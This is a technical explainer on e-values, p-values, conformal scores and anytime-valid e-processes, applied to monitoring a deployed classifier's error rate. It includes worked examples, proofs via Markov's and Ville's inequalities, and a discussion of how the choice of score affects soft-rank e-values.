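# E-values and p-values for monitoring deployed AI systems: conformal scores and guarantees that hold at any time

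## What do p-values, e-values and conformal scores measure?

An e-value is a number that measures how strongly data count against a hypothesis. The much older p-value does the same but satisfies a different mathematical condition, and the difference matters most when people check their data repeatedly and may act at any point. Operators of a deployed machine-learning system work this way, since inputs arrive all day, labels for some of them follow later, and the operators can raise an alarm or withdraw the model at any time. Conformal prediction, a family of methods with roots in the 1990s, turns the model's scores into p-values or e-values without assuming anything about how the model works.

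A company might use a classifier to sort customer messages into billing, technical and cancellation. At launch, it misclassified one message in ten. Every day, staff pick 50 messages at random and record the correct label for each; the rest are never labelled. The operators want to know whether the classifier has become less accurate.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the operators gather evidence against, here "the error rate is at most 10%". The choice of null depends on what they want to conclude. A team that had to show that its classifier was good enough would start from the opposite null, "the error rate is at least 10%", and hope to reject it. Rejecting a true null is called a false rejection, which in the running example means a false alarm. The level, α, is the highest probability of a false rejection that the operators accept, often 0.05.

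A p-value is a statistic that, when the null hypothesis is true, has probability at most α of being at or below α, for any level α. Operators who reject the null whenever p is at most 0.05 therefore have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the null is that the error rate is at most 10%, and 10 of today's 50 checked messages are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 10 or more errors would be 0.0245, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. So p = 0.0245, and the operators reject. This guarantee covers one look at one batch whose size they planned in advance. The e-process, the sequential form of the e-value, removes that restriction.

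An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. Small p-values and large e-values both count against the null. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, the standard book on the subject, Ramdas and Wang (2025) contrast p-values, which are defined by a constraint on a probability, with e-values, which are defined by a constraint on an expectation.

One e-value for the classifier is the product of 50 factors, one for each checked message, with a factor of 2 for each error and 8/9 for each correct answer. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that outcome at an error rate of 20% divided by its probability at 10% (0.2/0.1 for an error, 0.8/0.9 for a correct answer). If the true error rate is r, the expected factor is 2r + (8/9)(1 − r), which equals 1 at r = 0.1 and is smaller for any lower r. A product of independent factors that each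 have expectation at most 1 also has expectation at most 1, so the result is an e-value. Ten errors and forty correct answers give 2¹⁰ × (8/9)⁴⁰, or about 9.2.

To turn an e-value E into a decision at level α, the operators reject when E is at least 1/α. Markov's inequality shows in two lines that this works:

- Because E is never negative, the indicator that equals 1 when E ≥ 1/α, and 0 otherwise, is never larger than αE.
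- Taking expectations under the null gives P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

At α = 0.05 the threshold for the e-value is 20. Today's 10 errors give an e-value of 9.2, which is too low for an alarm, although the p-value from the same messages is small enough for one. An eleventh error would have brought the e-value to 20.7. The e-value needs this extra error because Markov's inequality, which sets the threshold, uses only the expectation of E. At an error rate of 10%, the actual chance of 11 or more errors is about 0.009, far below the 0.05 that the operators were willing to accept.

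Ramdas and Wang therefore advise against judging e-values only by the thresholds that correspond to familiar p-values. As an informal guide, they use a scale the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for likelihood ratios, on which a value above 3.16 is "substantial" evidence, above 10 "strong" and above 100 "decisive". The e-value of 9.2 would count as substantial. The scale may help a person reading a dashboard, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, so an automatic alarm still needs the threshold 1/α.

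### The e-value as a bet

Ramdas and Wang also interpret the e-value as the factor by which a bet against the null multiplies the stake. A skeptic pays 1 euro before the data arrive and receives E euros afterwards. If the null is true, the expected return is at most 1 euro, so the skeptic cannot expect a profit. A large return is therefore either luck or a reason to doubt the null. In the running example, the skeptic's 1 euro became 9.20 euros.

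The skeptic has to choose the bet in advance, and the e-value depends on that choice. The factors 2 and 8/9 are a bet that the error rate has doubled to 20%. A skeptic who expected it to rise to 50% would have used the factors 5 and 5/9, which are just as fair under the null. The same ten errors would then have produced an e-value of about 0.0006, because an observed error rate of 20% is much more probable if the true rate is 10% than if it is 50%. The p-value is 0.0245 either way. A tiny e-value can therefore mean that the skeptic bet on the wrong kind of failure, so it does not show that the classifier is healthy.

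The reciprocal of a p-value, 1/p, is the return on the best of many fair bets, picked after the result is known. For any number r fixed beforehand, a fair contract costs 1 and pays 1/r if the p-value is at most r, and nothing otherwise. If the p-value is 0.0245, a skeptic who bought the contract for r = 0.05 receives 20, and one who bought the contract for r = 0.01 receives nothing. The best contract was the one for r = 0.0245, which would have paid about 41, but nobody could have known to choose it beforehand. An exact p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null, so the average of 1/p is infinite, while the average of an e-value can be at most 1.

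A valid conversion between p-values and e-values loses some of the evidence. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, showed that a decreasing function f turns every p-value into an e-value exactly when its integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One such function is 1/√p − 1, which converts 0.0245 into about 5.4. In the other direction, 1/e, where e is the e-value, is a p-value when capped at 1, again by Markov's inequality, and no other valid conversion gives a smaller p-value. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11.

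### Conformal scores and prediction sets

Conformal methods use a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an example, meaning an input together with a label, fits the model. A common choice for classifiers is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the label. Unlike an error count, this score distinguishes between two correctly classified messages when the classifier was nearly certain of one and barely preferred the correct class for the other.

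A score of 0.63 means little until we compare it with the scores of a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. For the comparison to be fair, the new example and the calibration examples must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data, such as cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck. Customer messages sent before a price rise are probably not exchangeable with those sent after it.

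If a new example is exchangeable with the n calibration examples and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The conformal p-value is this rank divided by n + 1, where the rank is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one, plus 1 for the new score itself. Under exchangeability, this p-value is at most α with probability at most α, as the definition of a p-value requires.

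Usually the operators do not know the label of a new message. They can still try each possible label in turn, treat "this is the true label" as a null hypothesis, and keep the labels that they cannot reject. The labels that survive form the prediction set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common procedure, split conformal prediction, in four steps:

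1. Fit the model, and with it the score function, on one part of the data.
2. Compute the scores of the n examples in the other part, the calibration set.
3. Sort these scores in increasing order and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration messages have scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.65 and 0.83, and the operators accept α = 0.2. The threshold is the score in position 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 0.65. For a new message, the classifier's probabilities are 0.60 for billing, 0.37 for cancellation and 0.03 for technical.

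| Trial label | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | Conformal p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.40 | 3 | 0.4 | yes |
| Cancellation | 0.63 | 2 | 0.3 | yes |
| Technical | 0.97 | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The prediction set is {billing, cancellation}. Over repeated draws of a calibration set and a new message, sets built this way contain the true label at least 80% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this holds for any model, even a very bad one, and for small samples. A bad model produces sets so large that they give little information about the label. The guarantee is an average over all kinds of message, so the sets could cover nearly every billing query and miss many cancellations.

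The size of the calibration set limits how strong the evidence from one example can be. With nine calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so at α = 0.05 the operators could not exclude any label. They would need at least 19 calibration examples, and with exactly 19, a label would be excluded only if its score exceeded all 19 calibration scores.

A conformal p-value uses the ranks of the scores, while a conformal e-value uses their sizes. The soft-rank e-value, for instance, compares the new score with the average score. Both kinds of value are valid because of exchangeability. Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, calls the two approaches conformal p-prediction and conformal e-prediction. Operators who do not want their results to depend on one arbitrary split between training and calibration data can split the data several ways and average the results.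 The average of e-values is always an e-value, but the average of p-values need not be a p-value. For the usual ways of averaging p-values, theory guarantees only an error probability of about twice the nominal one, although in practice the error rate typically stays near its target.

### Where e-values came from

E-values were in use long before they had that name. Likelihood ratios, which are e-values when the null specifies a single distribution, have been used for about a century. Ramdas and Wang credit Jean Ville as one of the forerunners. In 1939 he made the martingale, the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, a central tool of probability theory. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in 1945, with tests that stop as soon as there is enough evidence. In 1956 John Kelly proposed that a gambler who repeatedly faces favourable odds should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which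 is now the usual criterion for choosing among e-values. Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling introduced confidence sequences in 1967. These are sequences of intervals that remain valid at all sample sizes simultaneously.

Researchers used e-values in machine learning before conformal prediction took its present form. In 1998 Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published a method for support vector machines, which are classifiers whose decision boundary depends on only some of the training examples, called support vectors. The method adds a new input to the training data with a trial label and trains the machine on all m examples. If the new example becomes a support vector, its value is m divided by the number of support vectors; otherwise its value is 0. With 100 examples and 20 support vectors, the value is either 5 or 0. These values average 1 across all m examples, so under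 exchangeability the new example's value is an e-value.

Researchers then called e-values "i-values", and soon gave them up for p-values. Vovk (2020) gives two reasons in *Cross-conformal e-prediction*. First, p-values lead directly to prediction sets whose probability of error is easy to state. Second, when a suitably randomized conformal predictor processes examples one at a time, its errors are independent, so a low probability of error leads to a low frequency of errors. Both are advantages for someone who runs a classifier. Researchers later returned to e-values for other purposes, including merging results and stopping at unplanned times.

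Between 2018 and 2020, several groups published closely related work under different names, such as "betting score". Vovk, Glenn Shafer, Peter Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang settled on the name "e-value" in 2020. Ramdas and Wang present e-values as complements to p-values rather than replacements. In their view, p-values are often the better choice when the design is rigid, and e-values when it is open-ended.

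The term "E-value" is also used for other quantities that are not bets against a null hypothesis. In BLAST, a program that searches databases of genetic sequences, the E-value is the number of equally good matches to expect by chance, so small values are significant. In studies of cause and effect, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value measures how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain away an observed association.

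## Why can an e-process be checked at any time when a p-value cannot?

The guarantee for the p-value of 0.0245 from one day's 50 messages covers only one planned look. The operators will look again tomorrow, and each further look adds another chance of a false alarm even if the classifier is healthy.

### What repeated looks do to a p-value

Suppose the operators run one independent test a week on fresh messages, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. In the running example, each test's actual chance of p ≤ 0.05 is only 0.0245, because error counts are whole numbers, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is still more than 70%. Dividing the level by the number of tests would restore the guarantee, but only if the operators knew that number in advance.

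They might instead pool all the messages labelled so far and recompute the p-value as the sample grows. Successive p-values then overlap heavily, so the chance of a false alarm builds up more slowly, but it still builds up. Ramdas and Wang point out that for most common tests, such as the t-test, anyone who keeps sampling until p ≤ 0.05 will get there with probability 1 even when the null is true. A two-sided test rejects when the estimate lies more than about 1.96 standard errors from the null value, which happens 5% of the time under the null at any fixed sample size. But this distance keeps fluctuating as data arrive, and by the law of the iterated logarithm its largest excursions grow roughly like √(2 log log n), where n is the sample size. That growth is extremely slow but continues without limit, so the distance eventually passes 1.96 and every other fixed threshold.

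In simulations, repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value inflates false rejections within realistic sample sizes. In *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which simulated a z-test on normal data with a true mean of zero, every stopping policy had more than doubled the nominal rate of false rejections by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes 10,000 simulated comparisons between two product versions that both had a 10% conversion rate. The share of false rejections rose towards 1 with a z-test recomputed at regular intervals, but stayed below 5% with two methods designed for continuous monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern for survey experiments in which simulated respondents chose between profiles at random. Checking after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the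 2,500th, severely inflated the false positive rate for the ordinary p-value, while the rate for the anytime-valid p-value stayed below 5%.

Statisticians have known about the problem of checking results before deciding whether to collect more data since at least the 1940s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the complaint to William Feller, who saw the practice in research on extrasensory perception in 1940, and to Francis Anscombe, who called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Still, in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about a decade ago, 56% admitted to having done it. After a well-known study reported benefits from "power posing", its lead author disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect while running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5. She wrote that this had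 seemed at the time like a way to save money.

Looking at the data early can make a p-value wrong even if the look changes nothing. Ramdas and Wang give the example of Bob, who plans 10,000 observations, looks at the data once halfway through, collects all 10,000 and reports p = 0.04. His boss, Alice, asks what he would have done if more than 4,800 of the first 5,000 observations had gone the same way, and Bob says he would have stopped. His p-value is therefore incorrect, because it assumes that every possible run of the experiment has 10,000 observations, when some would have had only 5,000. The error is negligible here because his threshold for stopping was so extreme. If he had been willing to stop at any halfway p-value of 0.05 or less, his chance of a false rejection would have been about 8.3% rather than 5%, and nobody could have detected this from his data.

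### The running product and Ville's inequality

The remedy starts from e-values E₁, E₂, … that arrive one after another. Ramdas and Wang call them sequential if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given everything seen before it. The factors 2 and 8/9 in the running example qualify, since under the null each newly sampled message is an error with probability at most 0.1, whatever happened earlier. (E-values that all reuse one calibration set generally do not qualify.) The running product starts at M₀ = 1 and continues as

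Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

Given the past, Mₜ₋₁ is known and Eₜ has an expected value of at most 1, so their product Mₜ has an expected value of at most Mₜ₋₁. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test supermartingale. If the expected next value always equals the current one, the process is a test martingale. The classifier's running product is a test martingale when the error rate is exactly 10%, and a test supermartingale when the rate is lower.

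The first day's messages gave an e-value of 9.2. Suppose the second day brings 7 errors in 50 messages. These results contribute a factor of 2⁷ × (8/9)⁴³, or about 0.81, so the product falls to 7.4. The third day brings 9 errors, which contribute a factor of 4.1, and the product rises to 30.5. The operators raise the alarm because the product has passed 20.

They may do so even though they never decided in advance how many days to wait. The third day was a stopping time, meaning that they chose to stop then using only what they had seen so far. "The first day the product reaches 20" and "the day the labelling budget runs out" are both stopping times. "The day the product is at its highest" is not, because nobody can recognise it without knowing the future.

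A test supermartingale has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. This result is the optional stopping theorem, usually attributed to Joseph Doob. Stopping has the same effect as betting nothing from then on, which multiplies the process by 1 at every later step. Because the decision to stop depends only on the past, the stopped process is still a test supermartingale, so its expected value at any fixed time n is at most 1. The process is never negative, so the bound also holds in the limit as n grows.

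Without that last condition the theorem can fail. A gambler with unlimited credit can bet one euro on a fair coin, double the stake after every loss, and stop at the first win, which leaves the gambler one euro ahead. The win comes with probability 1, so fair bets produce a certain profit, but the gambler may go deep into debt first. A skeptic whose wealth can never fall below zero cannot use this strategy.

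Ville's inequality follows. It states that if the null is true, the probability that the process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α.

1. Let τ be the first time at which Mₜ is at least 1/α, and pick any fixed horizon n. Stop at τ or at n, whichever comes first.
2. This is a stopping time, so the expected value of the process there is at most 1.
3. If the process reached 1/α by time n, its stopped value is at least 1/α. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most α.
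4. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the probability of reaching 1/α at any time at all.

An ordinary p-value is valid at any sample size fixed in advance, but it is not guaranteed to be valid at the moment when it first drops below 0.05.

The inequality means that a classifier whose error rate never exceeds 10% has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm, whether the operators watch it for a week or ten years, and whether they look once a day or after every message. A similar bound applies from any later moment. After the second day the product was 7.4. If the null is true, the chance that it will ever reach 20 from there is at most 7.4/20, or 37%, so a value like 7.4 does not mean that a false alarm has become unlikely.

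The proof uses only the expected value at stopping times, so Ville's inequality holds for any process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution the null allows. Such a process is called an e-process. Test supermartingales are the simplest kind, but other kinds are useful when the null includes many distributions. Suppose the operators want to test whether the error rate has stayed constant, without specifying the rate. They can imagine one betting game against each possible constant rate, all played on the same messages, and report the lowest wealth among the games. Whatever the true rate is, the reported number is no larger than the wealth in the game against that rate, so it is an e-value at every stopping time. Ramdas and colleagues describe e-processes in general this way, and note that for some nulls no useful test supermartingale exists but a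 powerful e-process does.

Any sequential test whose probability of ever falsely rejecting is at most α can also be expressed as waiting for an e-process to reach 1/α. The process equals 0 until the test rejects and 1/α from then on. Under the null hypothesis, its expected value at any stopping time is the probability that the test has rejected by then, divided by α. This is at most 1, so the process is an e-process. Abraham Wald's sequential tests from the 1940s already compared a running likelihood ratio with thresholds, but Wald designed each test around one stopping rule, while an e-process is valid under any stopping rule.

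### Why the bet must come before the observation

The factors 2 and 8/9 depend on how much the skeptic bets. If the error rate is 10%, a fair bet on "error" returns 10 times the stake after an error and nothing after a correct answer. A skeptic who stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth and keeps the rest multiplies that wealth by 1 + 9λ after an error and by 1 − λ after a correct answer. Setting λ = 1/9 gives 2 and 8/9. For any sequential e-value E, the corresponding factor is (1 − λ) + λE.

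A skeptic who bets everything (λ = 1) loses it all at the first correct answer, and the product then stays at zero no matter how many errors follow. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on e-processes that avoid it.

The fraction may change from message to message and may depend on all the earlier ones. Ramdas and Wang describe an "empirically adaptive" e-process, which always uses the fraction that would have made wealth grow fastest on the observations so far. If p̂ is the share of errors to date, that fraction is (10p̂ − 1)/9, or zero when p̂ is at or below 10%. With 10 errors in 50 messages it is 1/9, and with 25 errors it would be 4/9. The fraction needs a cap, because an error on the first message would otherwise make the skeptic bet all their wealth on the second. Ramdas and Wang suggest 1/2 as a default. With this method, the operators largely avoid having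 to guess in advance how badly the classifier might fail. If its error rate settles above 10%, the fraction settles at the best value for that rate (or at the cap), and the evidence eventually grows as fast as if the operators had known the rate from the start.

The fraction must not depend on the observation it applies to. Suppose the operators look at each label first, then bet 1/9 if it shows an error and nothing if it doesn't. The factors become 2 and 1, and their expected value at an error rate of 10% is 1.1. The product never falls, and it passes 20 at the fifth error, which a healthy classifier makes after 50 messages on average.

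Reading the message before placing the bet can be just as harmful, even if the label is still unknown. A classifier with an overall error rate of 10% might get 30% of long messages wrong. Operators who bet 1/9 on long messages and nothing on short ones then have an expected factor of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8/9, or about 1.22, on every long message, even though the null is true. The fraction they bet may depend only on information that, once known, still leaves the error rate at 10% or less under the null. To bet according to the text, operators need a null hypothesis about the error rate on each kind of message.

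The same restriction applies to the decision to stop. Personal judgment, news reports and the operators' mood may influence it, as long as each factor in the e-process still has an expected value of at most 1 given that information. An operator who stops today because of having already seen tomorrow's labels violates this restriction.

### The same data under two sampling plans

Ramdas and Wang illustrate the difference with eight coin tosses. A scientist receives the results 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means heads, and wants to test whether the coin is fair. Nobody recorded how the person who tossed the coin decided when to stop.

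If the plan was to toss exactly eight times, the p-value is the chance of seven or more heads, which is 9/256, or 0.035. If the plan was to continue until five heads in a row appeared, the p-value is the chance that this happens within eight tosses, which is 20/256, or 0.078. At the 0.05 level, the scientist should reject under the first plan but not the second. The data are the same, but a p-value also includes the probability of other results at least as extreme, and these depend on the plan. If the person had no plan, the scientist cannot calculate a p-value.

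For an e-value, the scientist picks an alternative, for instance a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Each head then multiplies the evidence by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each tail by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The product is 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5. (The book's text for this example divides by 2ⁿ where its general formula multiplies, which is evidently a slip.)

| Toss | Result | Running product | Highest value so far | 1 / highest value |
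|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | heads | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | tails | 1.13 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | heads | 1.69 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 5 | heads | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.40 |
| 6 | heads | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.26 |
| 7 | heads | 5.70 | 5.70 | 0.18 |
| 8 | heads | 8.54 | 8.54 | 0.12 |

The value 8.5 is valid under both plans because "after eight tosses" and "after five heads in a row" are both stopping times. It is also valid if the person stopped out of boredom. But rejecting at the 0.05 level requires a value of at least 20, so the scientist cannot reject under either plan. Someone who could be sure the person had followed the first plan would have rejected using the p-value.

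### Validity at one time and at all times

E-values are safe to check repeatedly only if they form an e-process. Suppose the operators compute a separate e-value from each day's 50 messages, never multiply the days together, and raise the alarm on the first day the value is at least 20. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 10% has a chance of about 0.009 of making the 11 or more errors needed to reach 20 on any given day, and a 97% chance of triggering the alarm over a year of daily checks. Each daily value is a valid e-value, but the sequence is not an e-process, because the value at the stopping time, the day of the alarm, is always at least 20. The running product of the daily values is an e-process.

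If the e-values in a sequence cannot be multiplied, for instance because each is a fresh calculation on all the data so far, the operators can use a weighted sum instead. They choose in advance weights that sum to 1, and at each time they report the weighted sum of the e-values up to then. Ramdas and Wang prove that this sum is an e-process. However, the more thinly the weight is spread, the larger a single e-value must be to trigger the alarm by itself. With equal weights over 365 days, a daily e-value would have to reach 7,300.

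Some p-values remain valid under constant checking, and the last column of the table contains one. It is 1 divided by the highest value the e-process has reached so far, so it is at or below α exactly when the e-process has at some point reached 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens under the null is at most α. Statisticians call such a quantity an anytime-valid p-value, or a p-process. After eight tosses, the one in the table is 0.12, which is higher than both ordinary p-values, but the scientist can report it without knowing the plan.

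The highest value an e-process has reached never falls, but it is not itself an e-process, so it can't be reported directly as the evidence. In the coin example, the process starts at 1, so after one toss of a fair coin its highest value is either 1.5 or 1. The average of the two is 1.25, and an e-process can't average more than 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Over a long period the expected highest value can be infinite, for the same reason that the average of 1/p is infinite. Ramdas and Wang compare relying on the highest value to judging companies by the greatest wealth they ever had. Operators who want a measure of evidence that never falls can shrink the peak with the conversion 1/√p − 1, which turns a peak of m into √m − 1. A peak of 100 then counts as 9, and a peak of 441 counts as 20.

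An alarm remains valid even if the e-process later falls. If it rises to 30 on Wednesday and falls to 12 by Friday, a rejection at the 0.05 level still stands, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that the process ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis to at most 0.05. But the operators cannot report 30 as Friday's e-value, which is 12.

The difference between guarantees for one time and for all times is thus separate from the difference between p-values and e-values. *Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) traces the second difference to a property unrelated to time. In Koning's example, one invalid p-value falls at or below 0.01 with probability 0.02, and another falls at or below 0.05 with probability 0.08. Koning chooses their distributions so that tossing a fair coin to decide which one to report yields a valid p-value. This cannot happen with e-values, because if two e-values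 both have expected values above 1, so does a random choice between them. Koning proves that every p-value that is invalid when read as an e-value (by taking 1/p) has the same distribution as such a mixture of invalid tests.

### Continuing an experiment, and hiding one

Sequential e-values also allow someone to extend a study that has already ended, which Ramdas and Wang call optional continuation. It differs from optional stopping mainly in its circumstances. Different people may run the second study, and those who designed the first may not have expected it.

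In one example, a scientist tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. To keep the chance of a false rejection and the chance of a missed bias at 5% each, the best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses and rejects fairness if at least 154 are heads. If 153 are heads, the scientist cannot toss some more and test again, because the first test has used up the permitted 5% chance of a false rejection.

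A scientist who had committed to e-values could continue tossing the coin. The e-value from 153 heads is 0.64, which slightly favours the null. If the next 50 tosses included 32 heads, their e-value would be 6.2, and multiplying the two would give an e-value of about 4 for all 330 tosses. The decision to continue and the design of the second experiment may both depend on the first result, because the second e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null whatever that result was. The classifier's operators could also adapt their test after getting an e-value of 9.2 on the first day, for instance by labelling 200 messages a day instead of 50.

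Separate institutions can combine their evidence in the same way, by multiplying e-values. Ramdas and Wang imagine a country whose promising vaccine trial encourages a second country to run its own, and then a third. Each country multiplies the running product by its own e-value. A wealthy country might start vaccinating when the product passes 20, while poorer ones without trials of their own might wait for 100. Combining p-values from these trials would be much harder, because standard methods such as Fisher's assume a fixed number of independent p-values, and here the second trial would not have taken place if the first had been discouraging.

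Participants cannot switch to optional continuation after an ordinary p-value has failed to reach 0.05, because that test has already used up the permitted probability of a false positive. A single e-value of zero would also reduce the accumulated product to zero permanently, so they may want to agree beforehand to multiply by (1 + E)/2 instead of E. Then no batch can reduce the product by more than half. They must choose the rule for each batch before they see it.

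They also have to count every batch, so the scientist with the coin can't leave out the 0.64 and report only the 6.2. An e-process allows a free choice of when to stop, but not of which data to include. If the person who tossed the coin eight times had left out the single tail, the e-value would have doubled from 8.5 to 17. Ramdas and Wang mention similar cases, in which someone removes the first few unwelcome results or reports the best of several batches. If the scientist knows how many batches there were, dividing the best e-value by that number corrects for choosing the best. The best of ten e-values, divided by ten, is never larger than their average, so it is still an e-value.

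Operators of a deployed system can weaken the guarantee by leaving out data, even with no intent to deceive. If they reset the product to 1 on the first day of every month, they discard all earlier evidence, including any that favoured the null. They are then running twelve tests a year, and their chance of a false alarm during the year can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The guarantee also assumes that staff choose which messages to label at random. If they label only the messages that customers complained about, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong, the product will typically pass 20 after about two dozen labels, even if the error rate over all messages has stayed at 10%.

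## How is an e-value computed from a model's scores?

The classifier's e-process has so far used only one fact about each checked message, whether the classifier got it right. Nonconformity scores contain more information, and the soft-rank e-value turns them into evidence. The null hypothesis is that the new example is exchangeable with the n calibration examples. The e-value is the new score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one:

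E = (n + 1) × S_new / (S₁ + … + Sₙ + S_new)

The scores must be nonnegative, and if all of them are zero, E is 1 by convention. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the formula to papers by Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas and by Nick Koning, and its use in conformal prediction to a 2024 paper by A. A. Balinsky and A. D. Balinsky.

The scores of the nine calibration messages from the earlier example add up to 2.81. For the new message, the trial label "technical" has a score of 0.97, which brings the total to 3.78, so the label's e-value is 10 × 0.97 / 3.78, or about 2.57.

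The proof that E has mean 1 uses only exchangeability:

1. Let T be the sum of all n + 1 scores. Suppose we know T but not the individual scores.
2. Under exchangeability, every score has the same expected value given T.
3. These n + 1 expected values add up to T, so each of them is T/(n + 1).
4. The expected value of E given T is therefore (n + 1)/T × T/(n + 1) = 1. This holds for every positive T, and E is 1 by convention when T is zero, so the overall mean is also 1.

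The conformal p-value from the same scores is never larger than 1/E. To see why, write the reciprocal as

1/E = (1 + S₁/S_new + … + Sₙ/S_new) / (n + 1).

The p-value has the same form as 1/E, except that it replaces each ratio with 1 if the calibration score is at least as large as the new one, and with 0 otherwise. The ratio is at least 1 in the first case and at least 0 in the second, so the p-value is never larger than 1/E. Ramdas and Wang describe 1/E as a smoothed rank, which explains the name "soft-rank". For "technical", the p-value is 0.1 and 1/E is 0.39.

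E also cannot exceed n + 1, because the new score is never larger than the total. For E to reach 20, the operators need at least 19 calibration examples, the same minimum as for excluding a label by rank at α = 0.05. But with exactly 19, E reaches 20 only if every calibration score is zero.

### How large must a score be?

Suppose the operators have 99 calibration scores with mean m and want to exclude labels at α = 0.1. They need E ≥ 10, which means 100 × S_new ≥ 10 × (99m + S_new), or S_new ≥ 11m. By contrast, the rank method excludes a label whenever its score is among the ten largest of the 100, however close together the scores are.

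How often a score reaches 11 times the mean depends on the distribution. If the scores are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the largest tenth are above about 2.3 times the mean. The chance that the true label's e-value reaches 10 is then 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 in 100,000, far below the 1 in 10 that the operators were willing to accept. Their prediction sets would almost never miss the true label, but they would contain many labels that the rank method excludes.

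Ramdas and Wang see no apparent advantage in using 1/E instead of the ordinary p-value for a single hypothesis and a fixed threshold. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) similarly concludes that e-values play no fundamental role in ordinary prediction sets, which either include a label or don't. The reason to compute E from scores is therefore what operators do with it afterwards, such as averaging or multiplying several e-values.

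### The choice of score

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change the soft-rank e-value a great deal, but it leaves the p-value unchanged because the p-value depends only on the order of the scores. The table compares three scores for the same nine calibration messages and new message. In the table, q is the probability the classifier gave to the label.

| Trial label | p-value | E from 1 − q | E from −log q | E from (1 − q)/q |
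|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Cancellation | 0.3 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Technical | 0.1 | 2.57 | 4.45 | 7.90 |

At α = 0.2, the threshold is 5. With the score 1 − q, the operators cannot exclude any label for any message, because a score of at most 1 gives an e-value of at most 10/3.81, or 2.62. With (1 − q)/q, the odds against the label, they exclude "technical" and obtain the same prediction set as the rank method. The odds work better here because they grow without limit as q approaches zero. For the same reason, one confident mistake in the calibration set can raise the average score so much that later e-values are all small.

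Multiplying every score by the same number leaves E unchanged, but adding a positive constant moves it towards 1. If the operators added 1 to each score in the 1 − q column, the e-value for "technical" would fall from 2.57 to 1.43. Ramdas and Wang suggest subtracting the smallest of the n + 1 values from each of them. They also give a family of exponential transformations with a parameter r. A larger r spreads out the largest scores more.

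A score that works well for a single decision can work badly when e-values are multiplied. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1, the odds score and the e-value are both 0, and multiplying by that e-value reduces all the accumulated evidence to 0. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use the score 1/q^(1/4) in an experiment that multiplies e-values. With the nine calibration messages, this score gives an e-value of only 1.9 for "technical", but a correct label with probability 1 still gets an e-value of 0.89. They list the choice of score as an open question.

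For one decision at a fixed level, the operators can match the rank method by using a step function that transforms the k largest of the n + 1 scores to 1 and the rest to 0. The e-value is then (n + 1)/k if the new score is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise. With n + 1 = 100 and k = 10, the e-value is 10 exactly when the rank method excludes the label at α = 0.1. However, it is the same whether the new score is the largest or the tenth largest, and it is zero 90% of the time under the null.

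Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation*, also arrived at a step function. They studied a method in which the user limits the number of labels in a set and then estimates how often such sets contain the true label. They found that, under certain conditions, a step function gives the tightest guarantee of any transformation that never reverses the order of the scores. Its exact form depends on unknown distributions, so they used a computable approximation. On common image benchmarks, the approximation reduced the average gap between estimated and observed coverage from 4.20 to 1.12 percentage points.

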